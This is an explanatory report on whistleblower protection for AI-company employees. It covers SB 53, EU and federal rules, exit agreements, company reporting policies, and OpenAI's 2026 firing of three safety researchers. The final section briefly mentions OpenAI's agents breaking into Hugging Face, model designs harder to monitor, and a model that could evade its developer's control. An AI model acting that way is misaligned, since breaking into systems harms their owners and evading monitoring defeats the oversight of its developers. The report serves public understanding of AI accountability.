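Anyone who believes in good faith that there is a problem may use the channel, but the ban on retaliation protects only employees who have reasonable cause for their belief. The Institute for Law & AI explains that an employee with a sincere but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, be identified by a manager, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes them. Identifying the employee may not be difficult if only a few people knew about a particular test. The Act does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify who made a report, or from letting its own lawyers run the channel.

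### What happens if the company retaliates

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, uses the same two-step burden of proof that helped the paint worker Wallen Lawson. An employee can also ask for a court order against the retaliation before trial. The judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter other covered employees from reporting. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company may still discipline the employee for something unrelated, so the parties would probably argue about what counts as unrelated.

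The civil penalty of up to $10,000 under section 1102.5 goes to the employee, but it is small for a large company. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 in less than 11 minutes. The maximum penalty for breaking SB 53's publication rules is $1 million, but it does not apply to retaliation.

The $10,000 penalty is for violations of section 1102.5, and section 1107.1 does not set a penalty of its own. A covered employee whom the company punished for reporting a danger that broke no law might therefore receive no penalty payment, even though SB 53 was meant to help such employees.

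Luskin criticises the Act for not specifying back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, and expects companies to litigate over what employees can recover. The Act provides that its remedies add to those under other state laws. Californians can already sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, and Luskin thinks AI employees have significant rights under that rule.

### How the bill became narrower

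State Senator Scott Wiener's bill originally defined who could report much more broadly. The text of 27 March 2025, also published as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covered contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers involved in managing the risks. It counted any cyberattack, including those directed by humans, and had no single-incident rule.

The early draft, though, was narrower than the final law in two respects. Its casualty threshold was more than 100 people, and the only violation it let employees report was a false or misleading statement about critical risk. The final law lets them report any breach of the Act's transparency rules.

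The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the 2 September text, still described protection for employees and contractors. Three days later, legislators amended the bill to remove the protection for contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) therefore lost protection. The committee attributed this and other cuts to "opposition concerns". Legislators had also dropped independent audits and reduced the maximum penalty for transparency violations from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly passed the bill 45–7 a week after the amendments.

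The Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the changes. Wiener could not recall the details, and a spokesperson said his office could not name those involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a technology trade group, and said Anthropic, which publicly supported the bill, had given "technical assistance". Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm from insiders revealing proprietary information. These accounts are good evidence that the industry wanted narrower protection, but they do not show which company asked for which change.

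TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another trade group argued in a joint letter that the state's whistleblower law was already robust and that AI did not need its own version. They also considered the phrase "specific and substantial danger" too subjective, since researchers often disagree about what is risky. The second argument has some force, but the first is weaker because it relied partly on a claim that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of dangers to public health, when that law is about fraud.

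Critics of the final version focus on the people it leaves out. Ganz and Koch argue that outside evaluators are best placed to check a model because they don't share the company's incentives, yet a non-disclosure agreement can stop them from warning the company's board or a regulator. They also think the law wrongly leaves the burden of warning about risks to employees, who may lose their jobs for it. A company must publish a summary of its risk assessment, but it need not report the details of a particular risk or act on it until harm has occurred.

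Wiener called the law a "very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. But the Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect such reports and also cover contractors.

Two main arguments support the narrower scope. The Institute for Law & AI, though critical of the limits overall, accepts that people responsible for critical safety incidents are likely to judge the risks best, so their reports should be better informed. Gandhi argued that the more people the law protects, the more of them might use it unfairly against a company and expose its trade secrets.

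The first argument supports valuing reports from safety staff, but gives little reason to leave others unprotected. An engineer outside the safety team may be the only person who knows that someone has switched off a safeguard. The reasonable-cause test already removes protection from people who are guessing, and SB 53 permits disclosure only to officials and certain colleagues, which limits the risk to trade secrets. A better defence is that eight state employees could not handle hundreds of weak reports, though the Legislature could have provided more staff.

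### New York

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has no whistleblower protection of its own. An earlier version would have protected employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly committee. New York will instead rely on its general whistleblower law, section 740, according to the Public Press.

AI workers in New York therefore have section 740's wider protection for contractors and for reports of public dangers, but they must usually tell a supervisor first. The RAISE Act also gives them more to report, because breaking its rules is a violation of law.

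### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Before then, someone who reported a breach had protection only if the breach also fell within a field the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act mainly concerned high-risk systems and did not postpone this article.

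The directive covers many more people than SB 53 does: employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants, former staff and the staff of suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the lack of such a rule in SB 53 could strongly deter reporting in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

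Someone reporting a breach in the EU needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. They can go to the company or straight to the authorities. The company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months, which is slower than SB 53's monthly updates. If the person then suffers a detriment at work, a court presumes it was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

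The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. The channel accepts anonymous reports, and the directive protects people who use it just as it protects those who report to a national authority. The office has been able to fine model providers since August 2026, so a report can lead to a fine.

Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if they cannot find an expert authority at home. Doing so would carry considerable risk. The directive operates through the national laws of EU member states, which would not normally govern a dismissal in San Francisco. The AI Office is not a "federal authority" under SB 53, and it is uncertain whether a Californian court would treat it as a government agency under section 1102.5. An employee at the same company's Paris or Dublin office would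 be much safer making the same report.

The directive's main limit is that it protects only reports of breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. It gives no general right to report a danger that the law does not cover. This gap matters less than it would in California, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger has probably broken that requirement.

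### The federal proposals

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with a bipartisan group of senators. The bill grew partly out of the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a House version, which went to the Committee on Education and Workforce (Congress.wiki, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). In August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues still described the Senate bill as a proposal.

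The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of AI security vulnerabilities, violations, and any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. SB 53 uses almost the same phrase but requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk, which brings in the law's casualty threshold, single-incident rule and three types of conduct. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the simpler standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not interpreted it to require a catastrophe.

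Under the federal bill, the employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have needed reasonable grounds for expecting a serious and identifiable danger to the public. That standard is still substantial, but it does not require an estimate of casualties.

Under the bill, employees could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone with authority inside the company. Senator Coons's office (2025) said the bill was part of an effort to inform regulators, independent researchers and the public about dangers that only technology companies know about. But the bill doesn't include researchers or the public among the recipients, so they would have to wait for an official to tell them.

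Accounts of the bill differ on two points. Luskin and Congress.wiki both write that it covers independent contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues treat that coverage as an improvement in a later version. Luskin describes the required state of mind as good faith, while *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes it as reasonable belief. AIWI is a nonprofit that advises insiders. Its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote both the August article and the critique of SB 53, so these sources are not independent of one another.

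The bill's remedies are more generous than California's. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation, and a company could not use an employment contract or forced arbitration to take them away. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that the procedure would follow Sarbanes-Oxley's and allow a jury trial, but employees would have at least three years to file instead of 180 days.

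In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical terms, this time expressly covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so an amendment can become law even if Congress would not have taken it up as a separate bill. As of 1 July, the Senate had not set a date to take up the defence bill, according to the Association of Old Crows' *Senate Moves FY 2027 NDAA Forward Amid Larger Uncertainty* (2026), and the amendment was still awaiting a vote when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

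The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan proposal that was still a draft in August 2026, also contains whistleblower terms. Sayidali and colleagues regard Grassley's bill as the strongest of the three proposals. They say the draft shares only "to an extent" the features they like in the other two, such as protection for both internal and external reports.

The table compares the rules that are in force with Grassley's bill. The SB 53 row describes the extra rights of covered employees.

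| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Belief required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Attorney General, federal authority, certain colleagues | Reasonable cause |
| New York section 740 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Illegal conduct or a substantial and specific public danger | Supervisor or public body | Reasonable belief |
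| EU directive | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and some other EU law | The company, national authorities, the AI Office; the public in some cases | Reasonable grounds |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees; accounts differ on contractors | AI violations, security vulnerabilities, or a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain colleagues | Reasonable belief, by AIWI's account |

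OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers the federal bill to SB 53 because it protects more people and more kinds of disclosure while safeguarding companies' legitimate interests. That is right on paper, but SB 53 has the considerable advantage of being in force.

### Whether an employee could report the mistreatment of critics

Suppose a safety researcher at a frontier developer sees a memo proposing to subpoena a small nonprofit to use up its budget on legal bills. She has good reason to think the memo is genuine, and she wants to tell the attorney general.

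SB 53's special protection would not cover her report, because draining a nonprofit's budget is unlikely to kill anyone and the Act's transparency rules do not regulate how companies treat their opponents. Grassley's bill and the defence amendment would probably not cover it either, because the memo reveals neither a danger to public safety or national security nor a violation connected with AI. The EU's AI Act has no rule about the treatment of critics for the company to break. New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5 would protect her only if she reasonably believed that the plan was illegal.

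She would be in a stronger position if the company had lied about safety while attacking the nonprofit. Suppose the nonprofit claims the company skipped a test for biological weapons risks, and the company publicly denies it. If she knows the denial is false, she can report a suspected breach of SB 53's ban on misleading statements. An employee in the communications department who had seen the test records could also report it, because section 1102.5 covers every employee.

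The laws would also help her if the company was attacking the nonprofit to hide a danger. If the danger was large enough, she could report it and use the memo as evidence that the company knew. But if the danger was lawful and put only 30 people at risk, SB 53 would not protect her for reporting it, even if the company had gone to great lengths to suppress the nonprofit's warning.

Encode's experience is an example of this gap. OpenAI subpoenaed the group in August 2025, while the Legislature was still amending the bill Encode had sponsored. The final Act gives OpenAI's safety staff no new right to tell the attorney general why the company subpoenaed Encode.

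## Confidentiality agreements, exit terms and company reporting policies

Laws against retaliation matter most to current employees. Once people leave, a company's main leverage over them comes from the agreements they signed, which at an AI company can put a large sum of money at risk.

### How a contract can silence someone the law protects

Technology companies often make employees sign a confidentiality agreement, which forbids them to share internal information with outsiders. Exit paperwork often adds a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company even when it is based on public facts. For example, a former lobbyist who had signed only a confidentiality agreement could still call the company's public campaign against a bill dishonest, but a non-disparagement clause would forbid her to say so.

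AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or similar units. These "vest" over several years, meaning employees gradually earn the right to keep them. If a contract lets the company cancel vested units or block their sale, a critic risks losing pay for work already done.

Many employment contracts also require disputes to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Hearings are usually closed, so the public may never learn what the company did, even if the employee wins. The parties have little right to appeal. Sarbanes-Oxley claims are exempt from arbitration, but an arbitrator can hear claims under California's section 1102.5.

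None of these terms cancels a legal right to report to the authorities. Section 1102.5 forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent protected disclosures, and SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make contracts that prevent covered employees from making such disclosures. But American courts generally enforce agreements that adults sign. The Institute for Law & AI points out that although judges sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, the agreement can still deter people who cannot be sure of this in advance.

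Suppose an employee has $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 10% chance that a court would let the company take it if she spoke out. Speaking out has an expected cost of $200,000, before legal fees, and usually earns her no money.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars. The agreement was secret, so outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed.

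Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that April after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human-level ability. By refusing to sign, he risked nearly $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a commentary on that spring's departures. His ordinary confidentiality agreement still applied, so he could criticise the company but not reveal its secrets.

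OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

Vox then published documents that made this harder to believe. One termination letter required departing staff to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Jason Kwon, who later defended OpenAI's subpoena of Encode, had signed the letter. Altman had signed documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. He may not have read everything he signed, but the terms appeared in several documents.

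In two cases that Vox reviewed, the employee had seven days to accept the agreement. In return, OpenAI offered only equity that the employee had already earned. A contract normally requires each side to give something new, so a court might have refused to enforce the agreement, but few people would risk most of their savings on that outcome.

Within a week of the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether everyone had received this message, since anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so. Piper later said she was confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the terms widely.

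The company said it still uses non-disparagement clauses when they bind both sides, in its survey response for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. It also said that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures, but not reports made internally or to regulators.

The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June 2024. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*. Six signed anonymously, The Hill reported. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

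- to make no agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The letter was about the risks of AI, so a company could accept all four demands and still forbid a former lobbyist from criticising its political spending.

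In July 2024 lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers argued in a complaint to the SEC that the company's employee agreements broke SEC rules. The agreements, they said, made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC and required employees to give up the rewards it pays for useful information. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, and no penalty against OpenAI over the agreements appears to be publicly known. The Information has since reported that the policy tying equity to silence is gone, a change that press coverage had secured before the complaint became public.

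### What the law stops a company from enforcing

The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which dates from 2011. The rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower rewards. The SEC does not have to find anyone who kept quiet because of an agreement. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 without having found anyone who had.

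Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC. A company can still enforce a confidentiality clause against someone who talks to a newspaper, and the rule doesn't help an employee whose concern has nothing to do with securities.

The federal trade secrets immunity in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code covers confidential reports to officials and lawyers, including reports unrelated to securities. An employee who sues over retaliation may also use the secret in the case if court papers that contain it stay sealed. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. An employer that omits this notice risks little, because it loses only the right to extra damages and legal fees if it later sues that employee or contractor over a trade secret.

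The federal immunity protects against liability under trade secret law but does not mention breach of contract, so a company could still try to sue over the confidentiality agreement itself. The immunity also requires a suspected violation of law. SB 53 protects a covered employee from dismissal for reporting a lawful but catastrophic danger, but the wording of the federal immunity does not clearly cover trade secrets in that report.

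The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 stops companies from enforcing non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses in disputes over sexual harassment or assault if the employee signed them before the dispute arose. A settlement signed afterwards can still require silence, and the Act does not apply to other subjects, such as AI safety or lobbying.

California restricts more kinds of clause. Since 2022, a settlement of a lawsuit or agency complaint about workplace harassment or discrimination cannot keep the facts confidential, although it can do so for the amount paid. An exit agreement cannot stop a former employee from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and a non-disparagement clause must state this exception. Under the statute, these acts include any conduct that the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. That might cover a false campaign finance report, but a court might read the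 statute more narrowly because it is mainly about discrimination.

The employer must also give a departing employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have met this requirement, though a week is little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk millions of dollars.

Suppose a policy employee leaves an AI company in California after signing a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement clause. The table shows what the company could still enforce.

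| What she does | Could the company enforce the contract? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the SEC that the company misled investors | No | Rule 21F-17 |
| Gives the state attorney general a secret memo about a false campaign report | Probably not | The trade secrets immunity applies, and courts dislike contracts that hide illegal conduct from the authorities |
| Tells a newspaper that her manager sexually harassed her | No | California's exit rule and the Speak Out Act |
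| Tells a newspaper about the false campaign report | Uncertain | It depends how broadly a court reads California's exit rule |
| Tells a newspaper that the company lawfully and secretly funded a campaign group | Probably yes | The information is confidential and the conduct is legal |
| Criticises the company's lobbying, using only public facts | Probably yes | The non-disparagement clause covers it |

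The company could probably enforce the contract in the last two cases, which are the ones that would help its critics most. If the company followed Anthropic and OpenAI in giving up one-sided non-disparagement clauses, she could criticise its lobbying, but she would still have to keep the donation secret.

### Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta's dispute with its former director of global public policy, Sarah Wynn-Williams, shows how a company can enforce such a contract, although the dispute had nothing to do with frontier AI safety. Wynn-Williams signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left in 2017. In 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir critical of the company, and Meta went to arbitration. According to the Future of Life Institute, an emergency ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. At that rate,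 40 critical interviews would cost her $2 million, about as much as Kokotajlo risked.

The British MP Louise Haigh accused Meta of trying to "silence and punish" Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former employee. Meta replied that Wynn-Williams had signed voluntarily and had to keep her word, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025). Meta's argument has some force, because people who accept severance pay in exchange for a promise should expect to keep the promise. But she agreed to the non-disparagement clause years before anyone could weigh what the public would lose by her silence. The emergency ruling concerned the contract and did not decide whether her book was true.

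The order did not stop the publisher from selling the book, and Wynn-Williams testified about her allegations to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025. However, she could not safely discuss them in a bookshop, and in 2026 her lawyer said that he could not promote the book either.

Other legal protections would have done little for her. California's current limits on exit agreements took effect about four years after she signed hers. The National Labor Relations Board has found some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses too broad, but the law it enforces doesn't protect managers, and a director of public policy probably counts as one.

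### What the companies' own policies cover

In their reporting policies, companies tell staff how to raise a concern and promise not to punish them for it. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an internal reporting channel but does not require them to publish their policies. The table compares five companies' policies, using OpenAI (2026) for OpenAI and AIWI and the Future of Life Institute for the other four.

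| Company and status of policy | Who may report | On what | To whom | Lobbying or legal tactics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: public | Staff, interns, contractors and others who provide services | Breaches of law or company policy; AI safety concerns | Managers, compliance, HR, legal, an anonymous line or outside authorities, including Congress | Not named; included if they break the law or company policy |
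| Anthropic: partly public | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Breaches of its safety framework | The officer responsible for the framework, or the president if the report is about that officer | Not in the public policy; a private one covers breaches of law and company standards |
| Google DeepMind: not public | Google's employees and extended workforce | Concerns under Google's code of conduct | Channels listed in the code | Unclear without the full policy |
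| Meta: not public, but summarised in its code of conduct | Meta personnel | Breaches of the code; a procedure for AI dangers is in development | Internal channels, including an integrity line | Unclear without the full policy |
| xAI: not public | Employees | Imminent threats to public safety, by its public statement | Government agencies | Not mentioned in that statement |

OpenAI's policy is the most detailed of those available. It applies to "business practices" as well as safety, and invites reports of misconduct that it does not list. An employee could use it to report a lobbying payment they believed was illegal. They could also report a colleague for destroying documents needed for a lawsuit, because the policy lists failure to keep such records as misconduct.

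An employee who thought a subpoena was lawful but vindictive would have a weaker case. OpenAI's policy defines misconduct as a breach of law or company policy, or a health and safety risk at work, and warns that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". OpenAI's lawyers are also among those who receive and investigate reports, though the company says it checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a case.

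The same policy lists media leaks as misconduct that staff should report. If an employee told a journalist about a secret lobbying campaign, OpenAI would expect colleagues who knew of the leak to report it. The policy does not distinguish leaks of model weights or customer data from leaks of embarrassing facts about the company's political activity. In the section for EU countries, OpenAI does acknowledge that the law sometimes protects disclosures to the press.

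OpenAI promises to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. It may also contact the employee 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask about retaliation. For safety concerns, the compliance team instead checks whether the right people are making a decision with enough information, and can take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI does not call this a formal investigation.

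OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy grew from 3 pages in 2024 to 13 in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version wholly or partly met 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. But the policy did not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide them anyway, but employees could not tell from the policy.

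AIWI also warns that a promise in an internal policy may not be legally enforceable. OpenAI says it will not retaliate against anyone who raises a safety concern in good faith, however small the danger. The promise is much broader than SB 53's protection for covered employees, but if OpenAI punished someone for reporting a small danger that broke no law, that person might have no way to enforce it.

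Anthropic's public whistleblowing policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. A communications employee worried about attacks on a nonprofit would have to use the private one. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised Anthropic's promise to monitor whether the system works, but noted that the company had not explained what it would measure. Anthropic has also publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, a step that may help a departing employee more than any reporting channel.

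The Future of Life Institute scored companies' reporting policies from 0 to 10 on 29 features. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Meta and xAI each scored zero on whether they tell staff that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing.

These scores are only a rough guide. The institute gave OpenAI zero on whether anonymous reporters can communicate with investigators, although OpenAI's policy describes a system that lets them. It based Google's high score largely on the company's own survey answers. A Dutch comparison of more than 70 companies' reporting systems put Google in the bottom three, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*.

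Even a good internal channel can be risky to use. AIWI reports that about 75% of whistleblower award recipients in the SEC's 2021 figures had first raised the problem internally, and that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had done so. These figures describe different groups and don't show how likely any one employee is to face retaliation. Internal reporting probably appears in so many retaliation cases partly because a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

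### The campaign to publish the policies

OpenAI first published its reporting policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, to persuade the other companies to do the same. In announcing the campaign, Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German nonprofit that hosts AIWI, named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral as not having published theirs.

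The campaign asks companies to publish their full policies first, and then evidence of how well they work, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and how many people suffered retaliation. It argues that a policy describes procedures and contains no valuable trade secrets. Publication would also let employees read the rules without asking for them. One AI employee told AIWI that even asking about whistleblowing procedures felt uncomfortable, and a former insider said that managers would automatically learn who had attended training on them. These are anecdotes from people who chose to speak to a campaign group, but a public document would solve the problem they describe with little burden on companies.

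One company, which The Information did not name, responded to the request by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. According to the same article, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic publicly supported SB 53.

Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025. AIWI called it the first AI company to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That description is generous, because California had passed SB 53 three months earlier and the law would soon require Anthropic to have an internal reporting channel. But the law did not require Anthropic to publish its policy, and the campaign may have influenced its decision to do so.

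By June 2026 the other four companies still had not published a full policy. The Future of Life Institute gave none of the five companies in the table any points for measuring how well their reporting systems work. In the Netherlands, by comparison, 54% of the companies in a 2024 study published statistics about their whistleblowing cases.

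## OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff in 2026 and the protection available to them

OpenAI promises in its reporting policy not to retaliate against anyone who raises a safety concern in good faith. Around 1 October 2026, about nine months after expanding that policy, it fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, while they say they were doing their jobs. The company has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Even if the researchers' account is right, the law would probably give them little protection.

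### The researchers and their work

Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, which is how well people can catch an AI model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Both helped investigate the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

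OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, access for six days, according to Nolan. When members of Congress demanded information about the incident in August, OpenAI partly cited the two organisations' assessments, according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who had led the request. About a month after giving that answer, OpenAI fired METR's technical contact.

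### What OpenAI alleged and how it investigated

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three researchers of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 8 October, the researchers published an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. OpenAI replied on X the next morning that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

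The company also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It has not said publicly what information the researchers shared, who received it or which policies they broke.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, used disappearing messages.

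How OpenAI got access to the phones is not public. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally bars employers from demanding employees' personal messages, but it lets them request messages that they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. So the search may well have been lawful.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because a security-conscious researcher with nothing to hide would want them, as would someone passing on secrets. They also make the dispute harder to resolve, because if the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether there was a leak.

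### What the three deny

Korbak, Wang and Balesni answer the allegations one by one in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in their social media posts. The middle column of the table gives the reasons the researchers say they heard from OpenAI, which has not confirmed them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
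| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew of and supported the work, he checked in with his managers, and he removed sensitive details before sharing materials |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

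Korbak says OpenAI told him its reason in a meeting but never in writing. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face when it spoke to Forlini.

The three also deny being the source of an article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They argue they had no motive, because the article undermined their attempt to get AI companies to agree to limits on such designs. They had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

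Both sides agree that Korbak communicated with METR, that Wang opened an email meant for someone else, and that Balesni shared at least some materials with people outside the company. They disagree about whether any of the information was confidential, whether the researchers had permission to share it, and whether OpenAI would have fired them for the same conduct if they had been less troublesome.

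According to Constantin, the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. They could sincerely believe this and still be wrong by OpenAI's standards. A researcher might remove a model's name and technical details from a document and consider it safe to share, while the security team thinks the remaining text reveals the design. Judging that would require seeing the document and the policy that applied at the time.

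### Whether the law would protect them

The table applies the four legal requirements for protection to each side's account, assuming that the three worked in California.

| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who disclosed? | Employees, whom section 1102.5 covers | The same, and probably "covered employees" under SB 53 |
| What did they disclose? | Company secrets, with no suggestion of wrongdoing | Information they needed to share for their work, and concerns about monitorability |
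| Who received it? | An outside expert, who is not a permitted recipient | Outside evaluators, who are not; also managers, executives and board members, some of whom would be |
| What did they believe? | Irrelevant, because the disclosure fails on other grounds | That losing monitorability is dangerous, probably with good reason |

The dismissed staff have no claim if OpenAI's account is correct. Their own account doesn't help them much more legally, because they describe their contact with outsiders as normal, authorised work. That is a good defence against an accusation of leaking, but whistleblower statutes protect people who report a violation or a danger, and answering METR's questions doesn't necessarily involve reporting either one.

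Their best claim would be that OpenAI punished them for internal warnings and used the outside contact as an excuse. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. He was working with board members and senior executives on commitments to keep models monitorable. If he told one of those executives that a planned model could evade OpenAI's control and kill more than 50 people, SB 53 might protect that warning. If he said the company was ignoring its published safety framework, he would not need to show any danger.

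The researchers have not published a warning of either kind. Their letter describes monitorability as an industry-wide problem, and a court might not consider that a "specific" danger. They would find it easier to show that their belief was reasonable, since they quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

An employee with reasonable grounds to think that a document revealed a violation would have been protected if they had given it to the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, but not if they had sent it to Greenblatt. Nolan reported that Bonta issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents in the same week as the firings.

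### Should disclosures to outside safety groups be protected?

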